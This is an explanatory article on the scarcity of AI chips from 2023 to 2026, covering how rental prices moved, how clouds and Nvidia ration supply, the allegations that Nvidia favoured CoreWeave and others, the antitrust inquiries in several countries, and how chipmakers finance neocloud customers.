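# How scarce AI chips are allocated, and who gets to train frontier models

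## AI chips, the shortage since 2023, and how a shortage is rationed

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market. Its chips are called graphics processing units, or GPUs, because it started out making graphics cards for video games. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, called the TPU and Trainium. For long periods since early 2023, buyers have wanted more AI chips than the industry could make. Having enough money was often not sufficient to get them. In the summer of 2023 some companies waited up to a year, while one start-up announced that it had acquired 22,000. The number of chips a developer can get limits the models it can train, so the firms and governments that allocate chips influence who builds advanced AI.

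Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, became the standard chip of the period. After it came the H200 and then the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, along with the GB200 and GB300, versions that add Nvidia's own central processors. To compare mixed stocks of chips, analysts convert them into H100 equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same peak computing speed.

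### Training, inference and clusters

Training a model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers, step by step, while it processes an enormous amount of text and other data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Suppose a run needs 10^26 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 a second in the number format common in training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real run. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly 8,000 years to finish the run, while about 32,000 chips would need three months.

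At every training step, each of those chips handles its own share of the data or slice of the model, and all of them must exchange results before the next step can begin. A slow network leaves expensive hardware idle, so developers train on a cluster, thousands of chips in one place joined by high-speed links. According to *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely read post on the first shortage, start-ups training language models most often asked for H100s connected by InfiniBand, a networking technology, at 3.2 terabits a second. The same post put the cluster behind OpenAI's GPT-4 at 10,000 to 25,000 A100s, and reported that Inflection, the start-up with the 22,000 chips, had used 3,500 H100s for a model on a par with the older GPT-3.5. A developer has reached frontier scale when it has enough computing power to research and train a model near the most capable of its time.

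Inference means running a finished model for its users. Each request uses one server or a few and is independent of the others, so an operator can spread the work over several sites and older chips. In 2023 a cloud executive reported that customers training across many servers all asked for A100s or H100s with InfiniBand, and that only inference customers asked for other chips. But *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that also arranges chip rentals, found that the largest models now run best on the newest GB300 systems, while H100s can still be the better value for some training. Training and inference compete for the same chips, and developers with popular products are the first to face this conflict. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that if forced to choose he would take more capacity for inference.

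A developer can buy chips or rent them. A server with eight H100s cost about $300,000 to $380,000 in 2023, so 3,500 chips cost roughly $150 million before the network and the building. One-year rentals that year cost about $3 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the rent on one chip matched its share of a server's price after about twenty months, though an owner also had to provide electricity, space and staff. Most developers rent at least some of their chips, from hyperscalers or neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), though Meta has mainly built for itself. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Customers can rent on demand by the hour or reserve capacity for months or years, often paying part of the price up front.

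Because of this arrangement, chips are allocated at least twice. Nvidia decides how many each cloud provider gets, and each provider then decides which customers can use them. When Microsoft's and Google's clouds ran out of H100s for large customers in August 2023, they had used up their allocations from Nvidia.

### Why supply rises slowly

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processors on silicon wafers, then mounts each one on a shared base beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which quickly supplies the processor with data. This mounting step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the packaged chips into machines, which then need a data centre with enough electricity to run them. In 2023 an H100 took about six months to make, and chip designers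 probably had to book factory space a year or more ahead, so an order that Nvidia had not foreseen in 2022 could hardly become a working chip before 2024.

The main bottleneck in chip production has changed over time. In 2023 it was packaging. TSMC could make enough wafers but could not package enough of them. High-bandwidth memory was also short, and the H100's came wholly or mostly from the Korean firm SK Hynix. Rival chips did little to ease the shortage. AMD needed the same packaging lines, and developers would have had to move their software off CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. One cloud executive estimated that the move would take two months' work, though an engineer who read the estimate thought it far too high. More convincingly, the executive also said that few companies wanted to be the first to risk almost $300 million on 10,000 chips that nobody had tried at that scale.

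By early 2026 ordinary memory had become the main constraint. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types were on course to reach about four and five times their levels of a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the memory had cost them, and some cloud operators delayed or dropped new clusters because their expected returns had shrunk. Capacity on TSMC's most advanced wafer lines was also short by then. Memory was still the largest constraint Nvidia named in August.

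Buildings and power are the slowest part to add. The research firm 451 Research estimates that the world needs more than 60 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 to run the GPU servers that manufacturers expect to ship, according to a Taiwanese news report (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). Developers cannot use chips without a building to house them, so a shortage of data centres can look like weak demand to a chip seller. Something like this seems to have happened in November 2026.

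### From the 2023 crunch to the unsold servers of 2026

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* has the longest public record of rents, with H100 prices going back to 2023. The ranges below cover the middle half of the prices in its survey, in dollars per chip per hour. The one-year contracts typically require the customer to prepay a quarter.

| Period | One-year contract | On demand |
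|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | no figure |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | no figure |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.50–3.10 | no figure |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | sold out |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | sold out |

The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 set off the first crunch. In the summer of 2023, Deccan Herald reported that Hebbia, a software company, could no longer get more servers from its cloud provider just by asking. Its contacts there either did not answer or put it on a four-month waiting list. Start-ups backed by the investment firm Index Ventures were quoted waits of up to nine months, and some lists ran to almost a year. Eric Jonas, who had left the University of Chicago to found a drug-discovery company, wanted 64 GPUs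 for six hours at a time and could not find them.

One-year rents hardly moved and, if anything, fell slightly between the first and second halves of 2023. Buyers without a contract did pay more. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which blends posted hourly prices with its contract survey, averaged $6.62 in the second half of the year. But contract prices stayed flat while the waiting list grew to nine months, so they did little to determine which buyers got chips.

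Rents fell through 2024 as the new supply arrived. The middle of the one-year range dropped from $2.80 in the first quarter to $2.00 in the fourth, then to $1.70 by October 2025. Cloud providers had idle chips and competed to rent them out. Most observers expected H100 rents to keep falling as the cheaper-to-run Blackwell chips came in, and financial analysts criticised providers that spread the cost of their chips over six years.

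Demand then rose sharply. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to over $30 billion, largely because of its coding agent. Image and video generation, freely downloadable models, and AI agents that work through long, multi-step tasks all used far more inference than before. By March 2026 the one-year H100 rent had reached $2.35, almost 40 per cent above its October low. Chips were scarcer than this price suggests. When SemiAnalysis tried to rent eight servers of H100s or H200s (64 GPUs, the number Jonas had wanted three years earlier), half the providers it asked had none available. Customers had already booked every cluster due to open before August or September. Some were renewing contracts on two- and three-year-old H100s at the original rate, and a few had begun to sublet.

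When Nvidia reported results in late August, Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told analysts that customers' forecasts would allow the company to double its revenue in the next year but that supply would limit growth to about 70 per cent. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) put the shortfall at more than $100 billion. Nvidia gave no such figure, but analysts expected revenue of about $411 billion for the current year, and the difference between 70 and 100 per cent growth on that base is about $123 billion. Resellers reported waits of up to a year. Dell and MSI were quoting 12 to 16 weeks for machines that Supermicro, which had bought stock in advance, could ship in two weeks.

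A demand figure based on customers' forecasts should be adjusted downward, because buyers who expect to receive less than they ask for have a reason to ask for more, and a cloud and its tenant may both count the same chips. In 2023, *Nvidia H100 GPUs* estimated total demand at about 432,000 H100s, worth $15 billion, but warned that some of it was double counted. The August 2026 number is good evidence of a shortage but weaker evidence of its size.

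Three months later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of rental capacity. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, according to a summary of that reporting by the Chinese financial newswire 财联社, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceX, which rents out part of its AI data centres, cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, noted that SpaceX's biggest tenants already paid about this much, so small renters were no longer paying a premium for scarcity. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on some 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which SpaceX then offered to others at around $5, below the market rate of $6.53.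 In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers described start-ups that were quietly trying to pass on capacity they had over-ordered.

Borrowing had become more expensive and data centres were late, so AI companies wanted fewer new chips. At the same time, SemiAnalysis estimates, a new American rule on remote access to chips returned to the market about 300 megawatts of capacity that overseas customers had been renting. It also estimates that 50 megawatts can run roughly 24,000 GB300 chips, so the returned capacity could run up to 144,000. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese report on SemiAnalysis's data, listed two larger additions on the way. An Nvidia programme with smaller clouds would add more than 600 megawatts, mostly on contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX is building three gigawatts, partly to rent out for short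 terms.

### Has the scarcity ended?

Observers disagree about the recent fall in AI chip rents, partly because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10 per cent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract types. It interpreted this as the market rebalancing after a year in which operators had locked nearly all new capacity into deals of up to five years. An index of actual rental deals from Ornn, a trading platform for GPU time, showed B300 rents down 24 per cent since mid-October. The investor Michael Burry thinks the fall in Nvidia's prices has only begun.

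Over longer periods, rents rose instead. According to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the B200's hourly rent was 28 per cent higher in November than in May, while rents rose 22 per cent on one-year contracts and 14 per cent on two-year contracts. Rents for the older H100 had risen nearly 60 per cent in a year, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). In the last week of November, the B200's implied rental price rose 4.7 per cent while that of the B300, a chip of the same generation, fell 5.7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

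A rising rent need not mean strong demand, either. Some analysts attribute the rise in H100 rents to tighter credit, presumably because companies that cannot borrow to buy new chips have to rent old ones. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, pointed out that GPU rents climbed over the year while the price of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill, plunged. Usage has surged, but customers' spending has slowed sharply. If the slowdown lasts, developers will find it harder to pay the rents of early 2026.

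Musk said in a post, covered by EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer are getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters are getting more expensive. SpaceX rents out GPUs, so he gains if customers believe this. But in early December SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s from others, which suggests there was no glut of such chips. It would accept only machines already running, and wanted them so that it could give the part of its Colossus 2 data centre it had not rented out entirely to training. Most plausibly, the shortage has eased for small renters, most of whom fine-tune models or run inference, and has eased much less for anyone who needs tens of thousands of linked chips right away. Buyers willing to wait are better placed than they were, since by early December they could secure 20,000 GB300s in a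 single order for delivery from February 2027.

### Price and its substitutes

Allocation means deciding which buyers get chips or chip time, how much they get, and when. Most markets allocate by price, which rises until demand matches supply. Rationing is allocation by something other than the highest price offered. Nvidia raised prices somewhat in 2023, according to *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, but not by enough to bring demand down to supply, and in the end H100s went to the customers Nvidia preferred. Since then, chips have reached their users in five ways, and a single deal often combines more than one.

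Price rations chips best at the edges of the market. In early 2026 customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200 "spot" capacity. These are spare machines that the provider can take back, and their price moves with demand. Buyers and sellers of large clusters negotiate rents in private, and until recently no neutral body published a reference price. S&P Global, the financial data company, began daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips only on 1 December 2026.

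A queue serves buyers in the order they asked, which helped firms that had bet on AI before ChatGPT. Queues could also form inside a company. In 2023, an anonymous source said Microsoft's own employees had to wait for GPUs, and compared it to waiting for a university mainframe in the 1970s. Buyers in a queue can also lobby suppliers. Hebbia's chief executive got customers and other contacts to make the company's case to cloud providers.

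When chips are rationed by length of commitment, the buyer who signs the longest contract is served first. This was probably the strongest of the five rationing methods for most of 2026, because five-year contracts took almost all new capacity before it opened and left very little for buyers who wanted a year or two.

Suppliers favor companies in which they hold a stake when they allocate chips. Inflection announced its 22,000 H100s together with $1.3 billion from investors that included Nvidia and Microsoft. At that time, most of the H100s in Microsoft's cloud were going to OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily.

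Governments can also ration chips by political permission. American export rules determine which countries may buy the best chips, and public programmes can give chosen users access. Docugami, a document-analysis start-up, had searched for GPUs for a year before it got computing time in 2023 through a US National Science Foundation programme.

### A hard case

Suppose a cloud provider keeps its posted rate at $2.35 an hour but starts requiring customers to sign for three years or pay the whole sum in advance. Some buyers who could get chips last month now cannot. That looks like rationing, though an economist might answer that the conditions are part of the price.

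The economist has a good case on prepayment, because the price increase it amounts to can be calculated. Three years at $2.35 an hour come to about $61,800 per chip. For a company that borrows at 10 per cent a year, paying it all on the first day costs as much as paying monthly at a rate 16 per cent higher. At 20 per cent interest, which is closer to what a young company would pay, the hidden increase is about 34 per cent. Prepayment also removes the cloud provider's risk of losing rent if the customer fails, so the provider has no reason to prefer an established customer to a new one with the cash. But a cluster of 3,500 chips requires $216 million up front, and a start-up that could have managed $6 million a month may be unable to raise that at any interest rate.

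The cost of a three-year term depends on how rents change after signing, which nobody knows in advance. A customer who took three years at $2.80 in early 2024 has paid about 23 per cent more than one who renewed each year at the going rate. One who signed at $1.70 in October 2025 had a bargain within six months. In April 2026 Silicon Data told SiliconANGLE (2026) that long contracts were not always cheaper than renting by the hour, because companies were bidding above the current rate to secure supply. The three-year term is no burden to a laboratory that knows it will need the chips, but it effectively excludes a customer who needs 64 GPUs for six hours.

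One sign that chips are being rationed rather than allocated by price is that a buyer who rejects the seller's condition can't get them by offering more per hour. This was often the case in early 2026. On-demand H100s sold out in February, yet SemiAnalysis's composite price index was $2.82 in January, $2.83 in February and $2.80 in March. Clouds set fixed on-demand prices and seldom change them, so the jump in demand used up the available machines without raising the price. Some of the largest neoclouds stopped renting out single servers.

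Neoclouds had a sound commercial reason to prefer long contracts with strong customers over higher hourly rates. A neocloud buys its chips largely with debt, and a five-year contract with a strong customer lets it borrow on good terms for the same five years. A six-month contract with a two-year-old company does not help it borrow, even at a higher hourly rate. The cloud still chooses the offer worth most to it, and in that sense it has not abandoned price. But the value of an offer now depends on who is making it, and a newcomer cannot change that by bidding higher. Requiring a three-year term without prepayment is therefore rationing, because it excludes any customer whose promise a bank would not accept, while full prepayment is a price that any customer with enough money can meet. In the spring of 2026 the clouds were asking for longer terms and more than a fifth of the total in advance,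 even on contracts of four years or more, where such deposits had been unusual.

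## How Nvidia chooses among its buyers

A cloud provider that turns away a start-up is often short of chips itself, because Nvidia decided months earlier how many the provider could buy. Nvidia publishes no rules for those decisions. Its executives have described them briefly, and other accounts come from buyers and reporters and are partly guesswork.

### From forecast to delivery

Before ordering, large buyers tell Nvidia how many chips they expect to need, and Nvidia uses these forecasts to book wafers, memory and packaging. Nvidia also tells buyers what supply to expect. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors on a call in February 2024 that cloud companies know which products are coming, roughly when, and how many they will get. Robison (2024) reported in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply* that cloud companies made up 40 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre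 business at the time.

The number of chips Nvidia allocates to a buyer is a maximum, and the buyer usually places the order with a server maker. In 2023, according to *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, buyers ordered from companies such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and Quanta, even for the DGX, Nvidia's own-brand server. They could discuss the deal with Nvidia but could not order from it. Hyperscalers dealt with Nvidia more directly, and anyone who wanted InfiniBand had to speak to Mellanox, the networking firm that Nvidia owns. A buyer can agree a price with a server maker and still get nothing, because the maker has no chips until Nvidia releases them. The exception is when the maker has bought stock in advance, as Supermicro did in 2026.

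The servers then need a building with power, cooling and network connections, and they arrive in batches. In 2023 a customer who ordered 5,000 GPUs could expect to use 2,000 to 4,000 of them after four or five months and the rest by about the sixth. If the building is late, the chips sit in storage. At that year's rent of about $3 an hour per chip, the owner of 5,000 chips would lose almost $11 million in a month, while another cloud with spare power could have used them.

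### Stated and unstated criteria

"We allocate fairly," Huang said on the 2024 call, adding that Nvidia tries "to avoid allocating unnecessarily". He mainly meant that it avoids sending chips to data centres that are not ready for them. Nvidia can check whether a data centre is ready, but fairness is harder to define. If Nvidia has 100 chips and one cloud orders 300 while another orders 100, it could give them 50 each, split the chips 75 to 25 in proportion to the orders, or serve whichever cloud asked first, and it could defend any of these as fair.

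According to cloud executives cited in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, Nvidia gave each cloud a basic allocation but also wanted to know who would use the chips. It treated a request from Microsoft for 10,000 H100s for Inflection differently from a request for the same number for Microsoft's cloud in general. If Nvidia liked the named user, it generally supplied extra chips that did not count against the cloud's basic allocation. It preferred well-known companies and start-ups with strong pedigrees, and it gave more to buyers who committed to bigger deals, paid more up front and looked unlikely to fail.

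Those accounts are anonymous and date from August 2023, but Charles Fisher, finance chief of the neocloud Lambda, has since described the same preference on the record. On a panel that The Information published as sponsored content, he said that Nvidia was happy to deal with Meta and Google but also wanted "the next Anthropic and OpenAI" as customers. Lambda sells to such companies, so he had a reason to say this. If he is right, a cloud with no spare chips can get more from Nvidia to serve a start-up that Nvidia likes, while an unknown start-up has to compete for the chips the cloud already has.

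Since late November 2026, Nvidia has required neoclouds to list their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre due to house them falls behind schedule. The Information first reported the policy, and *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that report. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the terms, so outsiders do not know how long a delay it would tolerate, or whether it would remove servers already delivered or only redirect chips still on order.

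Faisal links the new terms to the American rule on remote access, which had come out two weeks earlier. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* opens with a different concern, a possible glut of AI chips in 2027. The power to take chips back fits the concern about a glut better, since a late building has nothing to do with the tenant's nationality. The customer list could serve both purposes. If a developer needs 1,000 chips and asks three clouds for quotes, each cloud might order 1,000 in the hope of winning the contract, and Nvidia would see demand for 3,000. Once the clouds name their customers, Nvidia can find the same developer on all three lists and count it once.

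A neocloud's customer list is sensitive because Nvidia has competed for the same customers. Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Nvidia Muscles Into Cloud Services, Rankling AWS* that Nvidia once asked Amazon and other clouds to lease it Nvidia servers in their own data centres so that it could rent them out itself. Nvidia also does not always put its conditions in writing. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, says that sales staff and regional offices verbally passed on a limit on renting to Chinese firms. A neocloud that loses out under an unwritten rule will find it hard to prove that Nvidia applied the rule differently to someone else.

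Nvidia's own researchers have also been short of GPUs. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads its applied deep-learning research, told Fortune in April 2026 that his teams' main complaint was that they wanted more GPUs, and that much of his job was now finding them. When he asks Huang for more, Huang tells him, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, reported that Catanzaro's group had received more support over the previous six months, as colleagues came to see its freely downloadable Nemotron models as important to Nvidia's future. Nvidia seems to put paying customers first, but its internal projects also seem to get more support once managers think they will lead to later sales.

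### CoreWeave

CoreWeave, a neocloud that began as a cryptocurrency miner, is the main buyer Nvidia is alleged to have favoured. According to *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, it was the first cloud to offer H100s, in early 2023, because Nvidia gave it an earlier allocation. Google's cloud did not announce even a private preview until 10 May. The same post estimated that CoreWeave had 35,000 to 40,000 H100s, while Google's cloud, a far larger business, had about 25,000. Nvidia had invested in both CoreWeave and Inflection, which was testing a huge H100 cluster on CoreWeave's machines.

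The comparison with Google is weaker than it looks, because CoreWeave's figure counted bookings, including chips not yet running, and Google trains its own models on TPUs, so it needed H100s mainly for outside customers. CoreWeave also used InfiniBand, the networking technology that start-ups training language models were asking for. Amazon and Google had been slow to adopt it because they favoured their own networks. But InfiniBand is an Nvidia product, so a sale to CoreWeave also brought Nvidia networking revenue. Nvidia therefore had reason to supply CoreWeave both on commercial merit and out of self-interest.

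Hyperscalers still got to use some of the chips. In mid-2023 Microsoft signed a multibillion-dollar contract for CoreWeave's capacity, according to Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026). Nvidia's allocation had determined who owned the chips and who earned the rent from them.

An early allocation also helps a neocloud get more chips later, because it can use the first chips to sign customers and then borrow on the strength of those contracts to buy more. Nick Robbins, a CoreWeave vice-president on the same panel as Fisher, said that lenders will always finance construction that serves contracts with creditworthy customers. By 2025 CoreWeave had 33 data centres and more than 250,000 GPUs. *Neoclouds* (measuredai, 2026) reports that at the end of March 2026 it had 49 data centres and $99.4 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver. Nearly all of those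 sites were leased, which probably helped it to have space ready when chips arrived. Nvidia very likely favoured CoreWeave in 2023, and CoreWeave was also unusually good at building a business from the chips it received. The public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed to its growth.

### Why Nvidia does not simply charge more

Nvidia could have earned more in the short term in 2023 by charging as much as buyers would pay during the shortage. One reason to hold back is that it depends on a few very large buyers, some of which may cut back, as The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* noted in September 2026. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, reported that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre sales in its third quarter, while designing chips to replace Nvidia's.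 Neoclouds and AI laboratories bought the other $47.5 billion and, he wrote, build no competing chips. This oversimplifies the laboratories' position, since OpenAI has been developing its own chip with Broadcom, but it is true of most neoclouds.

An example with invented numbers shows why a seller might accept less money now. A chipmaker has 100 chips, and each costs $10,000 to make. If it charges $40,000 a chip, one giant cloud will buy 80 and a group of small clouds will buy 20. It could instead charge $30,000, cap the giant at 50 and sell the small clouds the other 50. A year later, supply has caught up and the price is $30,000 in both cases. The giant has designed its own chip by then and buys only 40 from the chipmaker. The small clouds, which have no chip of their own, buy two more for every one they received in the first year.

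| Invented example | Highest price | Lower price with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Price in year one | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Chips to the giant | 80 | 50 |
| Chips to small clouds | 20 | 50 |
| Profit in year one | $3.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Chips sold in year two | 80 | 140 |
| Profit in year two | $1.6 million | $2.8 million |
| Profit over both years | $4.6 million | $4.8 million |

In this example, rationing earns the chipmaker slightly more than charging the highest price, but only because the small clouds place repeat orders. If they later bought only one and a half chips for every one received, the chipmaker would earn $4.4 million by charging the highest price and $4.3 million by rationing. Small clouds may also rent their chips to the giant, as CoreWeave did to Microsoft. The repeat orders then depend on the same large customer, and they end when its own chip is ready. A chipmaker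 that wants to depend less on the giants therefore has reason to ask small clouds who rents their chips.

Keeping customers loyal is another reason for Nvidia to limit its prices. A hyperscaler that pays $40,000 a chip has more to gain from designing a substitute than one that pays $30,000, and a customer that felt overcharged may try AMD as soon as it can. Robison made a similar point about Huang's promise of fairness, arguing that customers who suspected favouritism might order more than they needed or look elsewhere.

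In 2023, some companies bought or reserved GPUs they did not yet need because they feared being unable to get them later. One cloud executive described a cycle in which scarcity led to hoarding, which made the scarcity worse. Low prices make hoarding cheaper, although people often cite hoarding as a reason to keep prices down. Allocating chips in proportion to orders also encourages over-ordering. If two clouds each need 100 chips and only 100 are available, a cloud that orders 300 while the other orders 100 gets 75 chips instead of 50. Sellers can discourage hoarding by checking that a buyer has a finished building and real customers, and they could do this at any price.

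Whoever gets an allocation from Nvidia at a low price can keep the savings instead of passing them on to developers. According to one buyer cited in *Nvidia H100 GPUs* in 2023, Oracle boasted of a special relationship with Nvidia and then quoted close to $4 an hour for an A100, nearly twice Google's price for the same hardware and commitment.

### The charge of favouritism

The case against Nvidia rests on four claims:

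1. Buyers want more chips than they can get, so Nvidia can choose among them.
2. It gives better supply to companies it has invested in and to clouds that design no rival chips.
3. It does so to protect its own position, and the favoured buyers are not simply the best prepared.
4. Buyers pay for good treatment by taking other Nvidia products or staying away from its competitors.

Nvidia does not dispute that it can choose among its buyers. Huang spoke in 2024 of allocating chips, and his finance chief said in August 2026 that supply was holding back growth. The servers left unsold in November have weakened this power somewhat, since a buyer Nvidia refuses can now more easily find chips elsewhere, but Nvidia can still choose who gets large clusters of the newest chips.

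Nvidia says it allocates chips "fairly", but the cases of CoreWeave and Inflection suggest that it gives friends better supply. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* speculated that Nvidia favoured Oracle and Microsoft over Google and Amazon. When Nvidia launched its own rental service, it started with Oracle. Microsoft and Google were to follow, but Amazon was not included. Still, the hyperscalers took 56 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the latest quarter, so designing a rival chip plainly does not cut a company off. They may have asked for far more, however, so that share does not rule out favouritism. Settling the question would require knowing how many chips each buyer requested and received, and when its buildings were ready. Nvidia has this information but has not released it.

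Nvidia's motives are harder to establish. When the American inquiry first made news in 2024, Nvidia answered that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. In allocation, merit would mean a finished site, good credit and money in advance, which are sound criteria that a seller with no interest in harming rivals would also use. It would be telling if Nvidia passed over a ready buyer that designs its own chips in favor of a less prepared company in which it holds shares, but nobody has documented such a case. Nvidia's power to take chips back offers a new test, because the company has put more than $170 billion at risk for neoclouds, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. If a neocloud that Nvidia backs runs late but keeps its chips while another buyer loses them, the charge of favoritism will be much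 stronger.

The most serious claim is that buyers pay in other ways, which a low price makes possible. In the invented example, a chip worth $40,000 sells for $30,000, so the right to buy one is worth $10,000. The seller could require each buyer to take its network equipment too, at $8,000 more per chip than a rival charges. The buyer would accept, since it would still be $2,000 ahead, and the rival would lose the sale despite its lower price. Nvidia can point out that AMD has signed deals worth billions with AI laboratories and clouds, which suggests that customers feel free to buy elsewhere. So far, the only public evidence that Nvidia has attached such conditions to its chips is that American officials are asking about it.

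### The antitrust inquiries

American law generally lets a company choose its customers, even in a shortage, unless it uses the choice to build or protect a monopoly. A preference for CoreWeave would be hard to challenge by itself, but making chips conditional on other purchases would be easier to challenge. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of a Reuters report of 28 October 2026, says that US Justice Department officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations to get them to buy its networking equipment and Groq processors too. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a start-up, and hired its founder in the same deal. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department is also examining whether Nvidia structured that deal to escape antitrust review.

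The inquiry began under the Biden administration and has continued under Trump. It has since spread to Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, two firms whose software manages work on large groups of chips, and to its agreement in September to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, for almost $13 billion. Officials are concerned that the Hugging Face deal would give Nvidia control of a key channel through which AI models reach users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and has promised that the site will keep supporting other companies' chips.

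On 6 December Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said there was no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). His statement does not settle the antitrust question, since the government normally brings monopoly cases in civil court. The Justice Department has not sued.

France's competition authority is closer to a decision. It raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing and later opened a case on Nvidia alone. In July 2026 its chief investigator, Umberto Berkani, said the investigation was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). In a 2024 study of generative AI, the authority warned that developers depend on Nvidia's CUDA software. It also raised concerns about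 Nvidia's investments in cloud providers such as CoreWeave, an issue closely related to how Nvidia allocates its chips.

The European Commission has gone less far. In late 2024 it asked Nvidia's customers and competitors whether the company bundled its products, without opening a formal case. That December it approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai without conditions.

China's market regulator has the most direct influence on how Nvidia allocates its chips. When it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms and barred it from forcing them to buy chips and networking gear together. In December 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had kept to those terms. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the anti-monopoly law, and said it would investigate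 further. Nvidia says it follows the law, but the two governments' rules conflict, because American export rules bar it from selling China its best chips and the Chinese conditions require it to keep supplying customers there.

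## When the chipmaker finances its customers

A neocloud that Nvidia has agreed to supply still has to pay for the chips. Banks usually lend only part of the price, and many refuse to lend to a young company unless a stronger one backs it. In vendor finance, a seller helps buyers pay for its goods. Aircraft makers and telephone-equipment companies offered it long before Nvidia did.

AI chipmakers finance their customers in several ways. The simplest is a short-term loan, as when a chipmaker delivers now and accepts payment in two months. A chipmaker can also buy shares in a customer, which gives the customer cash it never has to repay. With a backstop, the chipmaker promises to rent a cloud provider's chips, or to pay its landlord, if nobody else does. It may ask for a share of the provider's revenue in return. A chipmaker can also give a customer its own shares in exchange for orders, which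 amounts to a rebate paid in stock.

Nvidia now extends more direct credit to its customers, who owed it $63.1 billion at the end of July 2026, up from $38.5 billion in January. Tunguz found that the average time it took to collect a bill rose from 45 to 60 days in a single quarter, after two years between 43 and 46. He expects Nvidia to extend more credit to customers with weak balance sheets. But Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, attributed the jump to longer payment terms for "certain investment-grade customers", companies that could have borrowed elsewhere. Nvidia has mostly given weaker customers guarantees instead.

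### A loan secured on GPUs

*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes how neoclouds usually borrow. A financially strong customer, typically a hyperscaler, signs a contract of about five years and promises to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Relying on that promise, a lender advances 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of the hardware, with the chips as collateral, and the neocloud's shareholders put up the rest. The chipmaker and the server maker are paid immediately. The customer's rent covers the neocloud's running costs and loan payments, and the neocloud keeps what is left.

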